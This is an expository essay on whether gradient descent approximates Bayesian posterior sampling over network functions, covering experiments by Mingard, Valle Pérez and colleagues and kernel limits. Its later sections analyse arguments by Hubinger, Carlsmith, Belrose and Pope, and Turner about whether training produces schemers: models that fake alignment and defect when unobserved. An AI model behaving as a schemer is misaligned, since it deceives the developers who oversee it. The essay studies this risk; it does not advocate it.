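To connect the prior with training, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on 118 of its 128 possible inputs, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label the other ten. They estimated each function's Bayesian posterior probability and compared it with how often training found that function, averaging both over many training sets. The two agreed closely, with some scatter.

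Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task, so the group used Adam and a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong. They also had to choose the variance of the weights in the prior. A standard deviation parameter of 10 gave good agreement, while a value of 1 gave a much weaker correlation.

For larger networks they used a theorem from learning theory. If training on m examples samples the posterior, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected error ε on new data satisfies

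−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The upper bound on the error falls as P(S), the total volume of the functions that fit the data, increases. With 10,000 training images, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3 per cent on MNIST, where the bound was 13.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the error was 32.0 per cent and the bound was 48.5 per cent. The MNIST bound corresponds to a P(S) of very roughly 10^−620. If all labellings of the images were equally likely, P(S) would be about 10^−3010.

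The bounds followed the true errors when the group changed the dataset or replaced some training labels with random ones. This supports posterior sampling only indirectly, since bounds this loose would also hold for a training method that departed from the posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that trained weights had about a tenth of the variance assumed in their prior, and that a prior with the smaller variance gave much worse bounds. This may be a sign that training departed from the posterior, and they suggested that SGD might add its own bias towards better solutions.

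### Counting trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020; *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2021), Mingard and colleagues compared P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) function by function on more familiar data. Two trained networks almost never agree on every conceivable image, so the group treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed test set, whether or not those labels were correct. With 100 test images and two classes, there are 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30.

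To estimate P_SGD(f|S), they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopped each at its first error-free pass through the training set, and counted how often each function appeared. They discarded runs that never reached zero training error. In the main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to separate even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 images and squared loss. They estimated P_B(f|S) from a million samples of a Gaussian-process posterior.

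The 913 functions that both methods found held 97.7 per cent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 per cent under the posterior. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability for each method, and the two methods typically gave them probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process.

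The table lists the main experiments. The fully connected and convolutional networks all used ReLU units. The LSTM, an older type of network for text, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The ionosphere data are radar measurements with 34 features.

| Network | Data | Training / test inputs | Optimiser | Loss | Error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 × 1,024 | MNIST | 10,000 / 100 | SGD | Squared | 1.88% |
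| Same | MNIST | 10,000 / 100 | Adagrad, 64 extra passes | Squared | 1.53% |
| Same | MNIST | 10,000 / 100 | Adagrad, 64 extra passes | Cross-entropy | 2.63% |
| Same | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10,000 / 100 | Adam | Cross-entropy | 2.11% |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 / 100 | Adam | Cross-entropy | 2.25% |
| Convolutional with max-pooling | Fashion-MNIST | 10,000 / 100 | Adam | Cross-entropy | 1.96% |
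| LSTM | IMDb film reviews | 45,000 / 50 | Adam | Cross-entropy | 4.28% |
| Fully connected, 3 × 256 | Ionosphere | 301 / 50 | Adam | Squared | 4.59% |

A function's posterior probability and its probability of being found by training correlated strongly for the image data and less strongly for the LSTM and the ionosphere data. Changing the architecture also affected both probabilities similarly. For example, max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised both probabilities for one function that made a single test error.

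Comparing these results with the 10^30 possible functions exaggerates how demanding the test was. Mingard and colleagues (2020) found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. The probability of a function is then close to a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image, and the distributions match if the error rates on individual images match. Any two methods that classify nearly every image correctly and make mistakes on the same few ambiguous ones would concentrate on much the same functions. The experiment therefore shows that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same images at similar rates, which is still more than equal average accuracy would show.

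### Where the Gaussian process enters

The exact procedure for P_B(f|S) is to draw weights and keep those that fit, but this is infeasible for 10,000 images because almost no draw fits them. Every posterior probability in the table's experiments therefore comes from the corresponding NNGP instead of the actual network. The calculation also departs from the definition of P_B(f|S) in one of two ways, depending on the loss.

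For squared loss, the group used regression on the labels −1 and 1, as Lee and colleagues had done, and took the signs of sampled outputs on the test images. This method needs no further approximation, but it conditions on outputs near −1 and 1, not just on the correct signs.

For cross-entropy loss, they conditioned on the correct labels, as the definition requires. They approximated the posterior with expectation propagation, which replaces each yes-or-no condition with a Gaussian factor chosen to have nearly the same effect. They applied it separately to P(f) and P(S) and took the ratio. In earlier tests by Valle Pérez and colleagues, expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities. The points lay further from perfect agreement with cross-entropy than with squared loss, and it is unclear from these experiments whether SGD or the approximation was responsible.

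Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the infinite-width approximation directly on ten MNIST images. They took ten million samples of the weights of a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and counted how often each labelling of the images occurred. The frequencies closely matched those from the corresponding Gaussian process. This supports the approximation to the prior on ten inputs, but it doesn't test the posterior after conditioning on thousands, where small errors in the prior could accumulate. Mingard and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences when they sampled finite Bayesian networks by Monte Carlo methods.

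Mingard and colleagues (2020) also compared SGD with the NTK. The functions found in ten million samples from the NTK accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the probability under SGD, a much worse match than the NNGP posterior had given. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite ordering in wider networks. Mingard and colleagues had no explanation, but suggested that the NTK's assumption of infinitely small steps might be the cause. Kernel theory does not predict that SGD should match the NNGP posterior better than it matches the NTK, so the close match in these experiments is an empirical finding that needs a separate explanation.

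### Optimisers, batch size and random labels

Mingard and colleagues (2020) describe the match with the posterior as a first-order result and the effects of training choices as second-order. The choice of optimiser had a small but measurable effect. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions over functions, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed from each other.

Batch size, the number of examples used to estimate each step, also affected the results. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, the average test error was 1.13 per cent for batches of 32, 2.20 per cent for 128 and 2.67 per cent for 512. For batches of 512, making the learning rate four times larger lowered the error to 2.14 per cent and gave the most probable functions almost the same probabilities as with batches of 128. Under squared loss, larger batches gave lower errors.

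These effects are small compared with a range of 30 orders of magnitude, so "second-order" is a fair description for the group's main question, which was why networks generalise at all. But changing the batch size more than doubled the error rate, so training choices can matter a lot when the functions being compared all have large volumes.

The discrepancy was larger when the group replaced 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. The average test error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and only 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods still held 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 per cent of the probability under training. Training therefore found nearly all the functions with a high posterior, but it usually ended at functions that sampling from the Gaussian process did not find.

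The group's explanation is that noisy labels weaken the bias in the posterior. On clean data, a few accurate functions have so much more volume than the rest that details of training hardly matter. With noisy labels, the posterior favours accurate functions less strongly, and the far more numerous inaccurate ones make up for their smaller individual volumes. In further tests on clean data, the correlation between training and the posterior tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, which fits the same explanation. The claim that SGD approximates posterior sampling therefore depends on large differences in volume, which the two-weight network lacks.

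### Why gradient descent might follow volume

No theorem establishes the match for networks of this kind, but the group offers heuristic reasons to expect it, including a geometric one. Each function that fits the data occupies a region of weight space and has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. The two need not be the same size, but a function whose region is vastly larger than another's probably has the larger basin too.

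An older line of work connects SGD to Bayesian sampling through noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studies SGD at a constant learning rate, which moves to an optimum and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits approximate samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which SGD would follow Langevin dynamics, a random process known to sample posteriors. The gradient noise must stay constant during training, have the right overall level, and be equally strong in all directions, but in real SGD its strength differs between directions.

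Those results concern the long-run behaviour of SGD, whereas Mingard and colleagues (2020) usually stop training as soon as the network fits the data. They therefore prefer an analogy from evolutionary biology called the "arrival of the frequent". An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence, and some shapes correspond to far more sequences than others. In simulations, evolution tends to reach the shapes with many sequences first, in rough proportion to how often random sampling would produce them, without reaching a steady state. Training may likewise find large-volume functions first because they are easier to run into. The group says this analogy needs further work.

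### Weakening the simplicity bias

In the experiments up to 2021, the group could not change the simplicity bias very much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary this bias.

They returned to functions of seven binary inputs, this time with a ten-layer network of 40 units per layer. The network used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. If the random weights of a tanh network have a large enough standard deviation σ_w, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which two similar inputs become less alike at each layer until their outputs are almost unrelated. Random functions from such a network are therefore more irregular. In ReLU networks, σ_w has almost no effect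 on the bias.

The results depend on both the volume of each function and the number of functions at each complexity. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Let P(K) be the total volume of all functions with complexity K. If the volume of a single function falls like 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and P(K) is the same at every complexity. Zipf's law leads to the same conclusion if ranking functions by probability also ranks them from simplest to most complex. The 2^K simplest functions then hold about K/128 of the total probability, so each additional bit of complexity adds an equal amount.

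At σ_w = 1, the group found that P(K) was indeed nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions had about 10^25 times the average volume, compared with about 10^36 times for the most common function under Zipf's law. This bias was too weak to cancel the growth in the number of functions with complexity, so most of the total volume belonged to complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues (2025) then trained 1,000 networks at each setting on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. At σ_w = 1, the most common result was usually a function simpler than the target. At σ_w = 8, training typically produced functions more complex than the target, and errors on simple targets were much higher than at σ_w = 1. Networks at both settings performed badly on very complex targets. A simplicity bias can thus be very strong and still not make the typical trained network simple.

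An earlier version of the work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, shows how well the prior predicts the results of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.05 and m = 64, that is about 4 per cent. The predicted posterior over complexity is then

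P(K|S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m,

where the last factor is an average over the five most accurate functions of complexity K. The prediction matched the complexities that training produced reasonably well at both values of σ_w, for several targets and training-set sizes.

For this test, the group obtained P(K) by sampling the weights of the actual 40-unit network 10^8 times instead of using a Gaussian process. The test is the clearest evidence that the agreement does not depend on the infinite-width approximation. But it is a coarser comparison than the one on MNIST, because it groups all functions of equal complexity and averages over training sets.

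Raising σ_w changes where training starts as well as the prior, and Chizat and colleagues found that large starting weights can make training lazy and reduce accuracy on new data. On the seven-input problem, the successful predictions favour the prior as the explanation. The evidence from images is weaker because the problems were too large for the group to calculate the corresponding posteriors. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also made more errors as σ_w and depth increased, but those results are consistent with either worse starting points or a weaker simplicity bias.

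The later papers are more specific than the earlier ones about the simplicity bias. The 2018 claim was that volume falls exponentially with complexity. The 2025 claim is that it falls at exactly the rate needed to cancel the growth in the number of functions, although the direct evidence for this is the nearly flat curve in the seven-input system. Mingard and colleagues (2023) are more cautious about the role of training. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, and that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation, since Gaussian-process posteriors have no feature learning. They also say that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

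### Skalse's case for alignment researchers

Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 and 2020 papers, has urged alignment researchers to follow this work. He thinks it quite plausible that future AI systems with general intelligence will contain neural networks or something similar. People will then need to predict how those networks behave in new situations, and he finds it hard to imagine doing so without a deep understanding of how they learn from data. He considers inductive bias especially important because it bears on questions from why networks work at all to the risk of mesa-optimisation. Mesa-optimisation occurs when training produces a model, such as a schemer, that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

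If the posterior is a good guide to training, researchers could study such risks by estimating how much volume each kind of model has, without following gradient descent step by step. Skalse accepts that the optimiser, step size, batch size and length of training all affect the result, but thinks their effects are small compared with the effect of the parameter-function map. The measurements behind that judgement concern the labels that small networks gave to at most 128 inputs, and none of those networks had anything resembling a goal.

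## How arguments about scheming use the Bayesian picture

Arguments about scheming depend on assumptions about the volume of parameter space that schemers occupy, which nobody has measured, or about the associated simplicity bias. Several draw on Mingard and colleagues or on the spectral bias of kernel machines. The numbered versions below label the premises that need such results.

### Hubinger's case for low path dependence

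Hubinger considers both high and low path dependence in training. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can end at very different models, so predicting the result requires following how the model changes during training. If it is low, similar runs end at essentially the same solution whatever happens early on, so predicting the result requires only the data and the inductive bias. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence for low path dependence. He leaned slightly towards that view in 2022, though he thought both were plausible.

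1. Training continues until the model fully understands what the developers want and performs perfectly on the training data.
2. Three kinds of model can do this. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what they want and doing it. A schemer has some other long-term goal and complies for the time being.
3. The route through training makes little difference, so the inductive bias decides which kind appears. (Bayesian premise)
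4. The bias favours algorithms that take less code to specify in the weights. (Bayesian premise, in part)
5. All three kinds need the same knowledge of the world and the same machinery for pursuing goals, so their code differs in length only because their goals do.
6. If the developers' goal is complicated, the simplest long-term goal takes less code than either that goal or a reliable pointer to it.
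7. Training therefore favours the schemer, unless some other bias outweighs this one.

Hubinger also states the sixth step as a count of models. He says there is essentially one internally aligned model, more corrigibly aligned ones, and a huge number of schemers, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to comply.

Posterior sampling differs slightly from low path dependence. In the two-weight network, no function has more than half of the posterior, so even a perfect posterior sampler would produce different functions in different runs. Different runs reliably give similar behavior only if nearly all the posterior probability is on functions that behave alike. That was roughly true of the digit classifiers that Mingard and colleagues trained, but nobody knows whether it is true of a posterior that contains both schemers and honest models.

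Hubinger's main argument for the simplicity premise is that real-world data follow simple patterns, so a method that generalises well must prefer simple models. The Bayesian results offer separate support, but they concern a different kind of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a list of outputs, whereas Hubinger means the length of the algorithm that produces them.

He accepts that a bias towards fast algorithms would favour honesty, since a schemer has to work out that compliance serves its goal before it can do the task. But he expects developers to move away from this bias because it harms generalisation. His evidence is an experiment in which language models of different sizes learned to translate. The smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text. This evidence is indirect because it uses parameter count as a stand-in for the amount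 of computation.

Hubinger's argument for the high path dependence case has no Bayesian premise. Early training gives the model rough proxies for the developers' goal, and later the model learns how its own training works. Gradient descent could then improve performance by replacing the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want, or by turning them into long-term goals, which would give the model its own reason to comply. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier and improves performance sooner, so he expects schemers in this case too.

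He does not claim to know how strongly training favours schemers. He describes developers as some number of "bits underwater", where each bit doubles the odds of a schemer. He suggests that modest techniques might overcome 10 bits, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy counts

Carlsmith separates the count from the claim about simplicity. He calls the following version the strict counting argument, although he leaves its fourth step implicit.

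1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to perform well in training.
2. A schemer can perform well with a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers perform well.
4. Training is about equally likely to select any individual model that performs well. (Bayesian premise, if "individual model" means a setting of the weights)
5. Training therefore probably selects a schemer.

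Carlsmith doubts that the conclusion follows, because SGD might be biased toward one whole class of models over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have chosen Mexican food because he likes it better.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without a strong reason to expect otherwise. He admits that this reasoning is informal and unprincipled. It doesn't depend on a Bayesian premise, but it can't be used to calculate a probability.

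Carlsmith also shows how training might overcome a large imbalance in numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. Reaching a non-schemer then takes only 100 extra steps, which is few in a large training run. But gradient descent takes those steps only if they reduce the loss, so Carlsmith's hope depends on the schemer's extra reasoning making it perform worse.

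### Fifty parameters or fifty bits

The simplicity argument that Carlsmith examines has a shorter form.

1. SGD favours algorithms that use fewer parameters. (Bayesian premise, on one of two grounds)
2. Schemers can have a much wider range of goals than non-schemers, so the simplest goal that leads to scheming is probably simpler than the simplest goal of a non-schemer that performs well.
3. SGD therefore favours schemers to some extent.

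Carlsmith considers two grounds for the first premise. The one he finds more compelling is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them for other tasks, which should improve performance. This argument does not depend on Bayesian sampling. The other ground is evidence from Mingard and colleagues that random weights tend to produce simple functions. Carlsmith had not studied this work in depth, but he suspected that the theoretical bound behind it was close to vacuous, because it seems to hold for any distribution over weights. He found the measured link with Lempel-Ziv complexity more substantial.

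A preference for simple functions may not extend to goals. Simple theories of the world are often accurate, so a learner that prefers them tends to predict well. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning does not apply to goals, because there is no true goal for the model to discover. He also notes that if simplicity were all that mattered, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path of training can be ignored.

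Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer would save by having a simpler goal. He supposes that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 per cent of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty, or about a million per concept. But a schemer also needs to understand honesty in order to imitate it, so it saves parameters only in the pointer that turns a concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the model. Carlsmith treats this as an intuition pump and assumes that the best non-schemer goal has a label of about average length.

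Whether a saving of 50 parameters or 50 bits is small depends on why SGD favours simplicity. If simplicity helps by freeing parameters for other work, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. But if training samples from a Bayesian posterior, and each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, 50 bits change the prior odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. His conclusion that the saving is very small therefore depends on rejecting, or at least setting aside, this strong form of the Bayesian picture.

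### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the strict counting argument with one of the same form.

1. A network needs to compute a fairly specific function to generalise beyond its training data.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen data.
3. In this sense, more networks overfit than generalise.
4. Other things equal, SGD should therefore select a network that overfits.

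The conclusion is false, since trained networks regularly generalise. To show how badly the count fails, Belrose and Pope use a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalised to new pairs. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions agree with the training data. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these functions that get more than half of the other sums right was too small for standard software to compute. A rough calculation by hand puts it near 10^−185,000,000.

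Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so good generalisation must have another explanation. The experiments added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Many of them were close in weight space to networks that generalised well.

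The parallel refutes any argument that counts functions and treats them as equally likely, but not arguments about volume. This is because a generalising function can have far more volume than all the overfitting functions combined, and the Bayesian results from small networks suggest that it does.

Belrose and Pope also draw the parallel in terms of simplicity. An overfitting network could give the same output for every unseen input, which is simpler than adding, so a simplicity bias should favour it. This version is less convincing because the network would still have to store its training answers. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, and recording which inputs they belong to takes about 18,000 more, while a program that adds might need a few hundred. A schemer doesn't need to store such a list because it can work out the wanted answers from the information it has about its training,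 so it could need far fewer extra bits.

Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is to the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities it assigns depend on how the outcomes are divided up. Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to divide. In their view, a trained network learns many context-dependent habits, and a goal is a summary that people give of the resulting behaviour. If so, the network has no separate goal component that training could fill in many different ways.

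### A bias against sudden changes

Belrose and Pope go further and argue that what researchers know about inductive bias is evidence against scheming. One of their arguments relies on spectral bias.

1. Neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. (Kernel premise)
2. A schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape human control.
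3. The bias therefore makes schemers less likely.

They add that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Spectral bias could matter a good deal here because the training data contain no examples of the schemer's eventual change in behaviour. A kernel machine fits rapid variation only as much as is needed to fit its training examples, and otherwise tends to give outputs close to those it learned for similar inputs.

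But the argument depends on which inputs count as similar. In the kernel regime, the architecture and starting weights determine this before training. A network that learns features might come to represent "nobody is checking this" as prominently as the topic of a conversation. Behaviour that changes abruptly with the raw text could then change gradually with the network's representation of it. Honest models also have to react sharply to small changes in the text, since adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. Spectral bias is therefore some evidence against scheming when the kernel is fixed, but Belrose and Pope do not show that responding to the relevant cue would be high-frequency for a trained language model.

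### Who can count the weights

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who also rejects the strict counting argument, wrote in 2024 that a better version would have to compare the volumes of weight space that lead to scheming and to other behaviour. He cited evidence that volume is a good approximation to the probability that SGD finds a function, so he thought it was much more suitable than the number of functions. But he doubted that anyone understood networks well enough to estimate the volume for schemers. Turner limited his conclusion to models that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive light training on human feedback. He thought that deliberately training a system to act autonomously was more dangerous.

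Hubinger replied that his counting arguments had always been about parameterisations, and agreed that a count of functions fails. He gave the example of fitting points that lie on a straight line. There may be only one line through them, but many programs implement it, because a short program leaves the rest of the code free to contain anything. A program that memorises the points leaves less code free, so counting programs favours the line even though counting functions favours memorisation.

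Rearranging the units of a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged, so many parameter settings compute the same function. Turner found this hard to reconcile with Hubinger's remark that there is only one internally aligned model. Hubinger answered that the remark was a simplification for a talk. A single layer of 1,000 distinct units can be rearranged in 1,000! ways, or about 4 × 10^2,567. This factor would cancel from a comparison between two models that both use all 1,000 units, but not if one of them left more units unused. Nobody knows how many units an honest model or a schemer would need.

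Belrose instead objected to Hubinger's preferred formalism, which weights programs by their length, and saw no reason to expect gradient descent to behave like a search over programs. Belrose suggested the NNGP as a more realistic prior, with the NTK to represent training. Hubinger welcomed the idea but said connecting such low-level mathematics to a property like deception was very hard. Belrose then challenged him to give a counting argument using the NNGP, but the exchange ended without one.

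The Gaussian-process example with one training point shows what such an argument could calculate. After the network learns a positive output at (1,0), the probability of a positive output at 45 degrees is 0.88, so the log-odds of a negative one are about −2.8 bits. At 90 degrees they are about −0.8 bits. If "negative" stood for defection, the calculation would favour continued compliance, especially on inputs that resemble the training data. But the calculation only compares labels on chosen inputs. To compare goals, one would have to specify which outputs each goal implies in every relevant situation and then add up the probabilities.

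The dispute continued in comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. One critic of counting arguments pointed to a video-game agent that had learned to run to the right of the level, where the coin always was, instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes corrected this, although countless strange rules also fit the new data. A defender of counting arguments replied that the agent was too simple to scheme, whereas an AI capable of scheming could have almost any goal and still fit the training data, because it can give the right answers for strategic reasons. On this view, more varied training data would remove mistakes like the agent's without removing schemers.

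In May 2026, contributors to the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to revisit the problem of indifference. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. A defender of counting arguments suggested avoiding this ambiguity by considering every possible setting of the weights in a huge transformer, the type of network behind current language models. He expected friendly systems to be a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones. His opponent thought this was a more reasonable starting point but still not a prediction, because evolution readily produces legs even though very few of the possible DNA sequences that produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs.

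A distribution over starting weights resolves the ambiguity in Bertrand's paradox, because developers choose the distribution and can sample from it. It doesn't address the point about evolution, since volume predicts the outcome of training only if training approximately samples the posterior.

### A toy calculation of the odds

The following calculation is illustrative, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Suppose each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior probability. This is stronger than the simplicity bound of Dingle and colleagues, which gives only an upper limit. Compare one honest model with N schemers that differ only in their goals. Each schemer's goal takes d more bits to specify than the honest model's goal, and the instrumental reasoning that leads from the goal to compliance takes another r bits. If all the models fit the training data, then

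log2(odds of a schemer) = log2 N − d − r.

Let N be 2^40 and d be 10. The table changes only the cost of instrumental reasoning.

| Bits for instrumental reasoning, r | Log-odds of a schemer | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +20 | 99.9999% |
| 20 | +10 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | −10 | 0.1% |
| 50 | −20 | 0.0001% |

Above 30 bits, a schemer is less likely than not. An increase from 20 to 40 bits lowers the probability of a schemer from 99.9 per cent, which matches Hubinger's hopeful case of 10 bits underwater, to the 0.1 per cent that Belrose and Pope suggest. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary computer text. Carlsmith notes that description length depends on the programming language and that discussions often ignore the difference because it is only a constant, but here a constant of 20 bits would reverse the conclusion.

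Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about r in particular. Hubinger thinks it is close to zero because a capable model already has general machinery for working out how to achieve its goals, so a schemer needs extra computation when it runs but no extra code. Carlsmith thinks reasoning about when to comply and when to defect might well take additional parameters.

Counting goals and measuring their simplicity describe the same advantage. The defender of counting arguments in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also observed this. If a program leaves 40 bits of its goal unspecified, it has 2^40 possible completions, which together have the same prior probability as one program 40 bits shorter than each of them. Adding 40 bits for the number of goals and another 40 for their simplicity would therefore count the same advantage twice.

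This also limits how large the advantage can be. The prior probabilities of all goals add up to at most 1. If the honest goal takes L bits to specify, its share is 2^−L, so the schemers' goals together can outweigh it by at most a factor of 2^L. With Carlsmith's 50-bit label, log2 N − d cannot exceed 50. If instrumental reasoning takes more than 50 bits, the prior would then favour the honest model, however many goals could lead to scheming. Hubinger would probably reject the 50-bit figure, since he thinks a pointer to what the developers want is hard to specify correctly.

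The formula omits two further terms. The first is −log2 M, where M is the number of different honest models that would serve equally well. The second comes from the training data and matters if schemers sometimes make mistakes. A schemer with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of error on each example would have a chance of about e^−10 of completing a million examples without an error. That lowers the odds of scheming by about 14 bits, almost half the amount that brought the odds to even in the table.

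### What depends on the kernel results

Hubinger's argument for low path dependence and Belrose and Pope's argument from low-frequency bias reach opposite conclusions, but both take their account of inductive bias from the same body of theory. If that theory fails for networks that learn features, both arguments lose support. A critic of scheming arguments who rejects volume as a guide to trained networks needs separate evidence that spectral bias applies to them, and the same is true of someone who expects schemers and rejects spectral bias but relies on volume.

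If the kernel approximation fails, this weakens the low-frequency premise more than the claim that SGD approximates posterior sampling. The low-frequency premise relies on a notion of similarity between inputs, which feature learning can change. The claim about SGD could still hold, since part of its support comes from small finite networks whose weights Mingard and colleagues sampled directly.

Other arguments would be unaffected. The overfitting parallel relies only on the observation that trained networks generalise, so it would still refute an argument that counts functions. Hubinger's argument for high path dependence would become more important, because it describes how what a network represents changes during training. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument would also remain, as would his suggestion that scheming reduces performance.

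## The case that kernel results fail for networks that learn features

Arguments about scheming concern models that have learned concepts and can reuse them. Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer saves only about 50 parameters assumes that the honest model and the schemer both represent honesty and differ only in how they use it. A network in the kernel regime can't build such a representation, because its hidden units barely change during training. Critics conclude that the kernel and Gaussian-process results apply to a different kind of learner from the one in the arguments. On this view, a close match on handwritten digits doesn't show what happens on tasks that need learned hidden units, because random ones may be good enough for digits.

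### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

The NTK results apply to networks whose output is scaled by a factor of order 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden units. Mean-field scaling uses a factor of 1/n and a learning rate n times larger to compensate, so the hidden units still change during training however wide the network is.

A linear example can be solved exactly. Let

f(x) = (a_1 w_1 + … + a_n w_n) x / n,

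where all the weights start as standard Gaussian numbers, and train the network in tiny steps to output 1 at x = 1. Each w_j changes in proportion to a_j, and each a_j in proportion to w_j, which gives

w_j = w_j(0) cosh s + a_j(0) sinh s and a_j = a_j(0) cosh s + w_j(0) sinh s,

where s grows from zero as training proceeds. At infinite width the output is sinh 2s, and the tangent kernel at x = 1, including the larger learning rate, is 2 cosh 2s. By the time the output reaches 1, the kernel has risen from 2 to 2.83 and a typical hidden weight has moved by 0.47. With the factor 1/√n and a width of 10,000, raising the output by 1 moves a typical weight by only 0.005 and changes the kernel by about one part in 10,000.

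Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify all scalings of this kind for deep, fully connected networks. In a network with L hidden layers, the weights of layer l have a fixed multiplier n^(−a_l) and start with standard deviation n^(−b_l), and the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). Some choices are unstable, which means that the activations or the output blow up as the width grows. Others are trivial, which means that training never changes the output. For the rest, everything depends on a single exponent,

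r = min(a_{L+1} + b_{L+1}, 2a_{L+1} + c) + c − 1 + min_l (2a_l + [1 if l = 1]),

where the last minimum runs over the hidden layers. Training changes each unit of the last hidden layer by order n^(−r). If r = 0, the infinitely wide network learns features. If r is positive, the change vanishes and the network's output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. Every stable, non-trivial scaling therefore has either a feature-learning limit or a kernel limit, and none has both.

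The table gives the exponents for networks with at least two hidden layers. The standard parametrisation is the default in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

| | Standard, learning rate of order 1/n | NTK | Maximal update (µP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier exponent a (first, middle, output layers) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| Starting exponent b (first, middle, output layers) | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
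| Learning-rate exponent c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Infinite-width limit | Kernel | Kernel | Feature learning |

The standard parametrisation ends up in the kernel regime because of its learning rate. At initialisation, the output weights and the hidden activations are independent, so their products largely cancel in the sum over units. A training step aligns the activations with the output weights, and the products then add up. The learning rate must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep the output from growing without bound, and this makes it too small to change the hidden units at infinite width. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Yang and Hu found that the largest usable learning rate did fall in proportion to 1/width.

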